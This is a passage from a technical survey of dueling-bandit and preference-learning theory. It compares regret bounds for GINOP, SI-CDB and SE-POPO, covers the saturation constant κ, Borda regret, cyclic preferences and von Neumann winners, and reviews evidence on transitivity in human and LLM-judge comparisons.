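The slope-weighted sum produces the √T term and can be bounded without κ. The constant κ enters through the bound on the sum of squares, because the only general way to relate ω² to what the learner can measure is ω² ≤ κσ′(v)ω². In the linear case, the sum of squares grows only logarithmically with T, so κ no longer multiplies √T.

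This argument relies on average regret. Comparing B with C has zero weak regret, so a learner could play that pair every round without loss while the slope stayed at 0.0004. Zhang and colleagues similarly say that, in their own algorithm, controlling the quality of both options keeps the comparisons informative, even if only one option matters to the user.

### The eluder dimension

For linear utilities, the determinant of a design matrix limits how long the widths can stay large. General function classes have no such matrix, so both papers adapt the eluder dimension, introduced by Russo and Van Roy in 2013 and discussed in the previous section.

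Let v(z) be the true utility difference of a pair z, and f(z) the difference according to a candidate f. The excess loss of f on z is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true distribution of answers to the one that f predicts. For small errors it is about ½σ′(v(z))(f(z) − v(z))², so these errors add little to the loss when one answer is much more likely than the other, because σ′(v(z)) is then small.

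Ben Yahmed and colleagues call a new pair z independent of earlier pairs at threshold ε if some candidate f satisfies both conditions:

- its total excess loss on the earlier pairs is at most ε²;
- σ′(v(z))(f(z) − v(z))² is greater than ε².

The eluder dimension D is the length of the longest sequence of pairs in which each pair is independent of those before it, with one threshold, at or above a set minimum, used for the whole sequence. For linear utilities, D is of order d up to a logarithmic factor and doesn't depend on κ. Once the comparisons have tested every direction well, no candidate can fit them all and still have a large slope-weighted error on a new pair.

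SI-CDB uses excess loss in both conditions, with threshold ε instead of ε², and considers only thresholds below a chosen maximum. In 2025, Bakhtiari and co-authors had shown that the usual eluder dimension must grow with κ and proposed restricting it to small errors. Ben Yahmed and colleagues object that the 2025 analysis requires accurate estimates for every option, including those the learner doesn't play, and that the number of rounds without such estimates can grow in proportion to T. This objection doesn't seem to affect SI-CDB, which classifies rounds only by the errors on the pair it played.

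The eluder dimension leads to a regret bound by a counting argument. With high probability, every candidate that GINOP keeps has a total excess loss of at most 4r on past pairs. Suppose that in n rounds some remaining candidate has a slope-weighted squared error above ε² on the played pair. Sorting these n pairs into groups shows that at least one of them depends on about n/D − 1 separate groups of earlier pairs. A candidate with a large error on that pair must have an excess loss above ε² on each group. The total is at most 4r, so

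n ≤ (4r/ε² + 1)D.

Apart from the first few values, the k-th largest slope-weighted squared error is therefore at most about 4rD/k. Adding up the square roots gives a total of order √(rDT). In the linear case, r and D are both of order d, so the slope-weighted sum is of order d√T. The total regret of GINOP is, up to constants and logarithms,

2d√T + κd³.

The additive term looks larger than necessary. The published proof bounds the sum of the slope-weighted squared errors by order rD², which produces the d³. But if the k-th largest squared error is at most about 4rD/k, the sum is only of order rD log T. That would reduce the additive term to κd², the same as in the 2020 result for logistic bandits.

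The theorem assumes the Bradley–Terry link and a fixed set of options. The regret argument treats each round separately, so it would also hold if the options changed between rounds, as SI-CDB allows.

### SI-CDB: a greedy target and an optimistic opponent

SI-CDB chooses its two options separately. The target a is the option with the highest estimated utility û. The algorithm then searches over every opponent b and every candidate f in its confidence set for the combination that maximises

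2f(b) − û(b) − 2f(a).

Apart from a constant, this equals û(b) plus twice the amount by which b's advantage over a under f exceeds its estimated advantage. When utilities are linear and the confidence set is an ellipsoid, the score becomes û(b) plus twice the confidence width of the pair. This is CoLSTIM's rule for choosing a challenger, but with a larger bonus.

The coefficients 2, −1 and −2 are chosen to make the regret proof work. The search could have selected the best option x* together with the true utility u, so that combination can't score higher:

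2u(x*) − û(x*) − 2u(a) ≤ 2f(b) − û(b) − 2f(a).

Substituting this into the combined loss of the two options, and using û(x*) ≤ û(a), gives

2u(x*) − u(a) − u(b) ≤ [û(a) − û(b)] + [u(a) − u(b)] − 2[f(a) − f(b)].

The right side is at most e₁ + 2e₂, where e₁ and e₂ are the errors of û and f on the difference between a and b. As with GINOP, the bound contains only errors on the played pair.

Zhang and colleagues then divide the rounds by whether both errors are below a threshold c. If they are, the combined loss and the true gap between the options are both at most 3c. The estimated gaps are at most 4c, so the slope between true and estimated gaps is at least σ′(4c). For a small c this bound is close to ¼, and the counting argument gives a √T term without κ.

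In the remaining rounds, the proof uses the smallest slope, 1/κ. A large error then means an excess loss above c²/(2κ), and the counting argument limits the number of such rounds to about

(κr/c² + 1)D.

Each of these rounds has a combined loss of at most 4S. If c could be a constant such as ¼, the additive term would grow in proportion to κ. But the proof bounds the eluder dimension of linear utilities only for very small excess losses, and Zhang and colleagues set c = 1/√κ to stay within that range. For S = 5 this makes every error above 0.0067 a large one. It also turns κ into κ² in the final bound,

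d√(ST) + κ²S²d².

Both algorithms must solve a difficult optimisation problem for general classes. SI-CDB has to search over options and candidate functions together, and Ben Yahmed and colleagues leave efficient general implementations of GINOP to future work. The guarantees for both assume that the learner solves these problems exactly.

### What is new in the linear case

Ben Yahmed and colleagues contrast their linear bound with those for MaxInP, CoLSTIM and FGTS.CDB, which they all give as κd√T. They leave out RCDB-S, from the 2025 conference paper *Nearly Optimal Algorithms for Contextual Dueling Bandits from Adversarial Feedback* by Di and co-authors. According to Zhang and colleagues, RCDB-S already had a leading term of order dS^1.5√T for linear utilities, with no factor κ. It avoids this factor by using a matrix that weights comparisons by local slope, as H does.

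GINOP was therefore not the first duelling algorithm to remove κ from the √T term in the linear case. Kayal and co-authors had also removed it in 2025 for kernel methods, which measure similarity between options instead of relying on a fixed list of features. Ben Yahmed and colleagues describe their work as the first to study the complexity of preference bandits with general utility classes, although they cite a 2023 study of such classes by Sekhari and co-authors. The new result in both 2026 papers is a κ-free √T term for general classes.

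SI-CDB's leading term also grows more slowly with S, as √S compared with S^1.5 for RCDB-S. Ben Yahmed and colleagues treat S as a constant, but their margin r and bound on D are each proportional to S for large S, so GINOP's leading term is of order Sd√T. GINOP's additive term also contains extra powers of S.

### How small is the lower-order term?

Both papers call the κ term lower-order because the √T term eventually exceeds it. The table shows how many rounds this takes for d = 10, ignoring constants, logarithms and GINOP's extra factors of S.

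| Bound | S = 1 | S = 3 | S = 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GINOP, 2d√T + κd³ | 230,000 | 4 × 10⁸ | 10¹² |
| GINOP with κd² instead | 2,300 | 4 × 10⁶ | 10¹⁰ |
| SI-CDB, d√(ST) + κ²S²d² | 820,000 | 7 × 10¹³ | 3 × 10²¹ |

At a million comparisons a day, 10¹² rounds would take more than 2,700 years. For widely spread utilities, the lower-order term therefore makes up most of the bound in any realistic experiment.

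The new bound is still a large improvement on the old one. Ignoring constants, κd³ is smaller than κd√T for any value of κ once T exceeds d⁴, which is 10,000 rounds here. With S = 5 and 100 million rounds, the old bound is 2.2 billion, more than the maximum possible regret of one billion. GINOP's bound is about 22 million, or 0.22 per round.

The additive term is not always lower-order even in T. For kernel methods, GINOP's regret is of order γ√T + κγ³, where γ is the maximum information gain and plays the role of the dimension. For the commonly used Matérn kernel with smoothness parameter ν, γ grows like T^(d/(2ν+d)), where d is now the number of inputs. Ben Yahmed and colleagues assume ν > 3d/2, which ensures that γ³ grows more slowly than γ√T. With two inputs and ν = 2.5, this condition fails, and the κ term dominates for large T because it grows like T^0.86 while the other term grows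 like T^0.79.

On particular problems, the κ term can greatly overstate the regret that saturation causes. In the example with θ* = (4, 3), no candidate can put B's lead over C above 9.5 when S = 5. With accurate estimates, GINOP prefers B against C to A against B only while ω(B, C) is above 7, so some remaining candidate must put the lead below 2.5. Each duel between B and C lowers the expected log-likelihood of such a candidate by at least 0.077 relative to the true model. About 13r duels are therefore enough to rule it out, a number that doesn't contain κ. The learner only needs to know that the gap is large to drop C, and saturated comparisons show this very well even though they measure the gap's size poorly. Neither paper shows whether a κ term is unavoidable for duels in general.

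### Simulations

Ben Yahmed and colleagues compared GINOP with MaxInP, CoLSTIM and FGTS.CDB on problems with 30 options and ten features, over 2,000 rounds and 20 trials. GINOP had the lowest regret and also did best with 15 and 20 features. They attribute the difference to the other algorithms' dependence on κ.

This experiment is weak evidence for that explanation, because it has little saturation. The options have entries of ±1/√d and θ* has length at most 2, so the best and worst of 30 options typically differ by about 2.6 or less. κ for that range is about 16. The settings also disadvantaged CoLSTIM, which had to play random pairs for the first 300 of the 2,000 rounds.

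GINOP can't have used the theorem's margin in the experiment either. With S = 2 and ten features, the formula gives r of about 36,000, using Zhang and colleagues' bound on the size of the function class. Over 2,000 rounds, the log-likelihoods of two candidates can differ by at most 8,000. The theorem's confidence set would therefore exclude no candidate, and GINOP would keep choosing options that are far apart. The low regret must come from a smaller margin, for which there is no proof.

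A test with a kernel method is more relevant to saturation. The utility was the Ackley function, a standard test function with many local peaks, at 30 points between −5 and 5. As printed, its values at those points differ by up to about 12, which puts κ above 150,000. GINOP had much lower regret than POP-BO and MaxMinLCB, which have weaker guarantees, and similar regret to MR-LPF, the κ-free method by Kayal and co-authors. One would expect this pattern if dependence on κ were harmful, although the algorithms also differ in other ways.

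### Regret measured in win rates

Another way to deal with saturation is to change what counts as regret. In 2024, Xie and co-authors asked whether online training of language models from comparisons could avoid an exponential dependence on the range of rewards. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding exp(R_max) scaling in RLHF through Preference-based Exploration*, answer yes. Their algorithm compares a response y from the current policy with a response y′ from a fixed policy called the sampler. If y* is a response from the best policy, the preference-based regret of the round is the expected value of

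P(y* beats y′) − P(y beats y′).

The POPO subroutine chooses policies that fit past answers and have a high predicted win rate against the sampler. Its preference-based regret is of order √(dT) up to logarithmic factors, plus a term for the penalty on moving away from the initial model. The bound doesn't contain κ because deriving it doesn't involve converting win rates into utilities.

Low preference-based regret therefore doesn't guarantee high utility. In the example with θ* = (4, 3), suppose the sampler always returns C. A policy that always returns A wins 99.91% of its comparisons, while B would win 99.96%. Over 100,000 rounds, the preference-based regret of A is only about 50, well within a bound of order √(dT), which is about 450 even ignoring logarithmic factors. The loss in utility, however, is 0.8 a round, or 80,000 in total.

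Win rates are more informative when the sampler is good. Chen and colleagues prove that if y is at most 1 unit of utility better than y′, then

u(y*) − u(y) ≤ 20R · [P(y* beats y′) − P(y beats y′)],

where R = 2S is the width of the utility range. Their full algorithm, SE-POPO, therefore runs POPO repeatedly and uses each output as the next sampler. If the best policy beats the sampler almost every time, a policy with nearly the same win rate must be better than the sampler by at least a constant amount. After about R runs, the sampler is good enough for the conversion to utility. In the example, a first run against C might return A, and a second run against A could then distinguish B's win rate of 0.690 from A's 0.5.

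The number of comparisons needed for a policy within ε of the best is of order

dR⁷ log M/ε²,

where M is the number of candidate reward functions. A regret bound of order κd√T would instead require a number proportional to κ². For S = 5, R⁷ is 10 million and κ² is about 490 million. For S = 1, they are 128 and 91, so the polynomial bound has no advantage there.

SE-POPO's bound can also be weaker than GINOP's, even though GINOP's still has an exponential factor. If the learner makes its final choice at random from the options GINOP played, its expected loss is at most ε after on the order of d²/ε² + κd³/ε rounds. With d = 10, ε = 0.1 and log M close to d, and again ignoring constants, this is less than SE-POPO's bound until S reaches about 11. The two settings differ, though. Chen and colleagues assume that the win probabilities themselves are linear in d known features of the prompt and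 the two responses. A Bradley–Terry model with linear utilities generally doesn't satisfy this with the same d features.

Changing the definition of regret doesn't by itself remove the exponential factor. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) also bounds preference-based regret, but its √T term includes a factor of e^(O(S)). The algorithm adds a bonus for poorly tested directions, and in the theory the size of that bonus depends on the smallest slope of the link function.

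An experiment by Chen and colleagues shows how win rates can hide differences in reward. They trained Llama-3-8B in several rounds with a separate reward model as the judge. In one version, both responses in each comparison came from the current policy. In the other, one came from the initial model. After three rounds, the first version won 91.2% of comparisons with the initial model and had an average reward of −0.02, while the second won 89.4% and had an average reward of −2.63. (The printed table appears to swap these two rewards, since the main results and the accompanying text both match the order given here.) The second version continued to win easily against the initial model's responses, but it learned little from those wins about how to improve further.

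## Comparisons that no utility explains: Borda regret

Almost every guarantee so far assumes that each option has a utility. Wu, Jin and colleagues (2023), in *Borda Regret Minimization for Generalized Linear Dueling Bandits*, keep the GLM but drop that assumption. They describe each pair of options by its own known feature vector φ(x, y), of length at most 1, and set

P(x beats y) = μ(φ(x, y)ᵀθ*).

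Swapping the options reverses the sign of φ, so the two win probabilities still add up to one. The difference x − y is one possible φ. The estimation theorem still holds with φ in place of z, because its proof needs only a known vector and an answer with the right mean. But θ̂ no longer gives a score for a single option, and the earlier rules for choosing pairs rely on such scores.

### A circle of preferences

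Suppose a shopper compares three phones. D costs $300, E costs $350 and F costs $400, and each step up in price adds one point of quality. When the price gap is below $60, the shopper ignores it and tends to choose the better phone. When the gap is larger, the shopper tends to choose the cheaper one. The first entry of φ is the quality difference if the price gap is small, and the second is the saving in hundreds of dollars if the gap is large. The entry that doesn't apply is zero. With the logistic link and θ* = (0.85, 0.41), the win rates are:

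| First, second | φ | First wins |
| --- | --- | --- |
| E, D | (1, 0) | 0.70 |
| F, E | (1, 0) | 0.70 |
| D, F | (0, 1) | 0.60 |

If utilities explained these answers, u(E) − u(D), u(F) − u(E) and u(D) − u(F) would all be positive, because a symmetric increasing link exceeds ½ only for positive differences. But the three differences add up to zero, so no utilities can reproduce the table with any such link.

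If MaxInP used φ in place of x − y here, it would eventually eliminate all three phones, since each one loses to another. Its proof assumes there is a best option that no other option beats, and this problem has none.

A crowd can produce the same table even if every member has a fixed ranking. Suppose 40% of people rank the phones F, E, D, 30% rank them D, F, E, and 30% rank them E, D, F. Then 70% prefer E to D, 70% prefer F to E, and 60% prefer D to F.

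### Borda scores

Without utilities, the learner needs another definition of the best option. Wu and colleagues use the Borda score, which is an option's average win rate against all K options, with the comparison against itself counted as ½:

B(x) = (1/K) Σ P(x beats y), summed over all options y.

The scores are 0.467 for D, 0.500 for E and 0.533 for F, so F is the Borda winner, although D beats it 60% of the time. (Leaving out each option's comparison with itself would multiply every gap between scores by K/(K − 1) without changing the ranking.) Borda regret adds up the shortfalls of both options in each duel, 2B_max − B(x) − B(y), over all rounds. A duel between D and E adds 0.1, and a duel of F with itself adds nothing.

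Every set of options has a Borda winner, but the winner can depend on which other options are on the list. If the shop adds an exact copy of D, the scores become 0.475 for D and its copy, 0.55 for E and 0.50 for F. E now wins because it does well against D, and that comparison now counts twice.

The problem would be easy if only one of the two options counted towards regret. The learner could play x against a random opponent and treat a win as a reward with mean B(x). Any good bandit algorithm would then have regret of order √T. When both options count, the random opponents add a constant amount of regret per round, like the fixed reference in the section on reductions.

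### Why the rate rises to T^(2/3)

Wu and colleagues prove that every learner has Borda regret of at least order d^(2/3)T^(2/3) on some problem. Their construction has 2^d good options and equally many bad ones. Two good options tie, and so do two bad ones. Good option i beats every bad option with probability

¾ + b_iᵀθ*,

where b_i is a distinct list of d signs, and every entry of θ* is Δ or −Δ. The Borda score of good option i is 5/8 + ½b_iᵀθ*, while every bad option scores 3/8. The best option is the good one whose signs match those of θ*.

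The learner can't find the best option from duels between good options, because all of them are ties. It has to play good options against bad ones, and each such duel adds at least ¼ to the regret. After n of these duels, the learner knows each entry of θ* to within about 1/√n. If Δ is of order (dT)^(−1/3), the learner needs on the order of (dT)^(2/3) of these duels to determine the signs of the entries, which adds regret of at least that order. With fewer, a fixed share of the signs stays uncertain, which adds regret on the order of dΔ per round, or again (dT)^(2/3) in total.

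In an ordinary linear bandit, exploration adds less regret as the learner eliminates bad options, but under Borda regret the regret from an informative duel never falls. For d = 6 and a million rounds, ignoring constants, (dT)^(2/3) is about 33,000, compared with 6,000 for d√T.

The construction contains no cycle, but no utility model fits it. In a utility model, two options that tie have equal utilities and so equal win rates against every bad option, which is not true here. The problem is hard because of this mismatch and because the target is Borda regret. A learner that only wanted an option that no other option beats could pick any good one.

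### Explore, then commit

BETC-GLM, the first of Wu and colleagues' two algorithms, separates exploration from exploitation completely:

1. Play random pairs until V, now the sum of φφᵀ, is large enough.
2. Find a G-optimal design, which is a way of dividing comparisons among pairs that makes the largest width as small as possible.
3. Make about d/ε² comparisons in those proportions.
4. Estimate θ̂, predict every win rate, and average the predictions to estimate each Borda score.
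5. Play the option with the highest estimated score against itself for all the remaining rounds.

After step 3, the norm of φ(x, y) in V⁻¹ is at most ε for every pair, so each predicted win rate is off by at most order κε√d. Exploration costs at most order d/ε² and the later rounds at most order κε√d · T. Wu and colleagues set ε = d^(1/6)T^(−1/3), which gives regret of order

κd^(2/3)T^(2/3),

up to logarithms. This matches the lower bound apart from κ. Reducing ε by a factor of κ^(1/3) would balance the two costs better and replace κ with κ^(2/3). With few options, a different setting gives κ(d log K)^(1/3)T^(2/3), but the theorem then requires T to exceed a multiple of κ⁶, which is about 735,000 for κ = 9.5.

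For the three phones and T = 100,000, step 3 takes about 3,400 duels. The learner then picks F almost every time, according to a large-sample calculation. The theory guarantees much less, because the confidence radius from the section on estimation allows an error of about 0.2 in each score, and F leads E by only 0.033.

The other algorithm, BEXP3, allows θ* to change from round to round, even adversarially, but requires a linear link, μ(v) = ½ + v. It keeps a probability for each option and draws both options of a duel independently from these probabilities. It then uses the single answer to form an unbiased estimate of the current θ*, and raises the probability of options with high estimated Borda scores, while mixing in some uniform exploration. The published regret bound is of order (d log K)^(1/3)T^(2/3).

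That rate is for constant λ₀, where λ₀ is the smallest eigenvalue of the average of φφᵀ over all pairs. If the vectors φ have length at most 1, λ₀ is at most 1/d, so the 1/√λ₀ in the last line of the proof adds a factor of at least √d. With different values for the two tuning parameters, the same proof gives a bound of 6(log K/λ₀)^(1/3)T^(2/3), which matches the published rate when λ₀ is of order 1/d.

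Wu and colleagues ran each algorithm 50 times for a million rounds. On the hard construction with d = 6 and 128 options, both had lower regret than three methods that ignore features. BETC-GLM again did best on EventTime, a dataset in which crowd workers compared pairs from 100 historical events. However, Wu and colleagues gave each pair a random feature vector in that test, using the same vector for pairs with equal win rates. The test therefore shows that BETC-GLM works when pair features are informative, but not that such features are available in practice.

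### When the pair features are differences

If φ(x, y) = x − y, utilities exist and the best option x* has the highest Borda score as well. The link's slope is at most ¼ in the logistic case, so moving from y to x* raises the win rate against any opponent by at most a quarter of the utility gap. Averaging over opponents gives

B(x*) − B(y) ≤ ¼(u(x*) − u(y)).

Average regret counts half of each option's utility gap, so Borda regret is at most half of average regret. All the √T bounds for MaxInP, CoLSTIM and their successors therefore also apply to Borda regret. The lower bound of order T^(2/3) doesn't apply, because the learner can now find out which of two good options has the higher utility by duelling them, so it can stop playing bad ones.

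### What a fitted utility model converges to

A learner who doesn't know that preferences are cyclic might still fit a Bradley–Terry model. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, show where the estimate ends up when every option has its own free utility, the pairs are uniformly random and the data are unlimited. The likelihood equation for option x is

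Σ σ(û(x) − û(y)) = Σ P(x beats y) = K·B(x),

with both sums over all options y. The left side is the same increasing function of û(x) for every option, so the fitted utilities rank the options by Borda score. (Siththaranjan and colleagues add a small penalty on large utilities to ensure that a solution exists.)

For the phones, the fitted utilities are −0.13, 0 and 0.13. The model predicts that F beats D 57% of the time, while the actual rate is 40%.

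The result depends on uniform sampling. If the judge compares only two of the three pairs, a utility model fits the answers perfectly, and each phone can come out best:

| Pairs compared | Fitted ranking |
| --- | --- |
| E–D and F–E | F, E, D |
| E–D and D–F | E, D, F |
| F–E and D–F | D, F, E |

In every row the confidence widths shrink to zero as the answers accumulate. In the first row, the learner becomes certain that F beats D in about 85% of comparisons. The width measures only how far the estimate is from its limit, which depends on the choice of pairs. If the model is wrong, a narrow width therefore guarantees nothing about the best option. With uniform sampling and free utilities, the limit does at least have the correct Borda ranking, but online duelling algorithms don't sample uniformly, because they concentrate on the options they already rank highly.

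Even the correct Borda ranking can summarise mixed preferences poorly, because a mild majority preference can outweigh a strong minority one, as in the earlier example of two groups of annotators. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a college-admissions chatbot whose mostly high-income users steer it away from information about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Ratings would measure the strength of these preferences, and a least-squares fit to ratings converges to the average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues also propose predicting a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single number, so that a wide distribution can indicate disagreement.

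### The von Neumann winner

Another standard target, the von Neumann winner, allows the learner to randomise. It is a probability distribution over options that wins at least half of its duels on average against every other distribution. It always exists, because it is the equilibrium strategy of a symmetric game in which two players each pick an option and the player whose option wins the duel scores a point.

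For the phones, it plays D with probability 0.4, E with 0.2 and F with 0.4. Against D, this mixture wins 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.5 of its duels, and it also wins half against E and half against F. It plays D as often as F, although D has the lowest Borda score. Adding a copy of D doesn't change the probabilities of E and F, since the two copies can share D's probability. Wang and colleagues cite a 2016 result that no other solution concept satisfies both this kind of consistency when options are copied and consistency when two populations merge.

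To find the von Neumann winner, they run two learning algorithms against each other and reward each for winning, much as in Sparring. Their theorem covers sequential tasks in which judges compare only final states. If each algorithm's regret after n episodes is at most c√n, then 16c²/ε² episodes produce a policy that no opponent beats more than ½ + ε/2 of the time. Unlike with Borda regret, the learner doesn't need to keep playing poor options. In Wu and colleagues' construction, every good option is a von Neumann winner.

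*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, without ties, every von Neumann winner is a mixture exactly when no single option beats all the others. If three labellers each rank n responses completely at random, the probability that one response beats all the others falls roughly as 1/√n, while the probability of at least one cycle approaches one exponentially fast. These results also hold when rankings are not equally likely, as long as their weights stay within fixed bounds. Labellers who broadly agree on quality would produce far fewer cycles, so how common cycles are in practice is an empirical question.

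### Do real comparisons fit a utility model?

Counting cycles isn't enough to tell whether a utility explains the comparisons, because noise alone creates cycles. In the running example of A, B and C, a judge who follows the Bradley–Terry model exactly and answers each pair once produces a cycle about 15% of the time, and a judge who flips a coin does so 25% of the time. A better test compares how often the cycles run in each direction. Under the Bradley–Terry model with independent answers, both directions are equally likely for any utilities, but the phone shopper produces one direction about eight times as often as the other.

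Psychologists distinguish two conditions for win rates. Suppose x beats y and y beats z, each at least half the time. Weak stochastic transitivity requires x to beat z at least half the time. Strong stochastic transitivity requires x to beat z at least as often as the larger of the first two win rates. Every model based on utility differences implies the strong condition. According to *Boundedly rational expected utility theory*, a review by Rieskamp and co-authors found little evidence that people violate the weak condition but ample evidence that they violate the strong one. People's choices may therefore usually have a consistent order, even though no link function turns utility differences into the observed win rates.

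Studies that allow for errors support the first half of that conclusion. Schmidt and Stolpe (2011), in *Transitivity in health utility measurement*, found neither substantial nor systematic violations when people compared health states. *Individuals with ventromedial frontal damage display unstable but transitive preferences during decision making* tested whether each person's choices could come from a ranking that changes but is always transitive. Participants made 15 choices for each of the ten possible pairs of five items. Under such a changing ranking, the three win rates around any circle add up to at most 2. The win rates in the phone example add up to exactly 2, so it passes this test even though no utilities explain it.

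The method used to classify people as intransitive can matter as much as the data. Brown, Davis-Stober and Regenwetter (2015) argue in a commentary that *Neural signatures of intransitive preferences* identified intransitive people with an index that no model of choice supports.

Evidence from language models used as judges is more direct, because researchers can ask about all three pairs. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) compared answers from four sets of three models to the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval, a test set for chatbots. The researchers presented each pair of answers in both orders and averaged the results. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences formed a cycle on 4.0% to 8.5% of instructions, with the highest rate when the three models were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo's rate was 21% to 23%, close to what coin flips would produce, and the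 order of presentation affected its judgements on more than 96% of instructions. GPT-4-Turbo also produced some cycles on instructions where order made no difference, so position bias can't explain all of them.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports a lower rate, 2.0%, for GPT-4o's labels on the Nectar dataset. Both 2025 studies found more cycles when the judge reasoned step by step before answering. A noisy Bradley–Terry judge could produce these rates, so none of them alone shows that a utility model fails.

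The human data behind EventTime look less consistent. Wu and colleagues conclude that no overall order fits the matrix of observed win rates and that strong stochastic transitivity hardly holds. But they don't report how many of the violations are larger than sampling error would produce.

### When an approximate fit is enough

A utility model can be wrong and still lead to good choices. When Xu and colleagues averaged over all instructions, they found no cycles among 20 chatbots and only small departures from the Bradley–Terry model. In one case the model predicted a win rate of 0.68 and the observed rate was 0.72. A ranking from a Bradley–Terry fit to all pairs also agreed better with human votes than a ranking by win rate against one fixed opponent, with a Spearman correlation of 96.4% rather than 95.0%.

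Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) provide similar evidence for single answers in *LFQA-HP-1M*. They used a sample of 5,074 human judgements to fit a logistic model to the differences between two answers' scores on nine criteria, such as completeness and factuality. This is the difference model from the start of the report, and it predicted people's choices about as well as the best language-model judges.

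Models without utilities also take more computation. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) points out that early pairwise preference models can represent cycles but need evaluations that grow with the square of the number of responses. Ranking 100 responses takes 4,950 comparisons with such a model, while a reward model needs 100 scores.

The estimation theorem shows how close the fit must be. Suppose every win rate is within η of a difference model with some weights θ°. Each answer then has a bias of at most η as well as noise. The biases add at most η√n to the norm of N in V⁻¹, so the error of an estimated utility difference along z is at most

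(β + κη√n)‖z‖_{V⁻¹}.

With a G-optimal design, ‖z‖_{V⁻¹} is at most √(d/n). The noise term still shrinks as n grows, but the bias term can remain as large as κη√d. For κ = 9.5, d = 2 and η = 0.02, this is about 0.27 units of utility. That is small enough for the learner to rule out C in the running example, but too large to guarantee the right choice between A and B, however many comparisons the learner makes.
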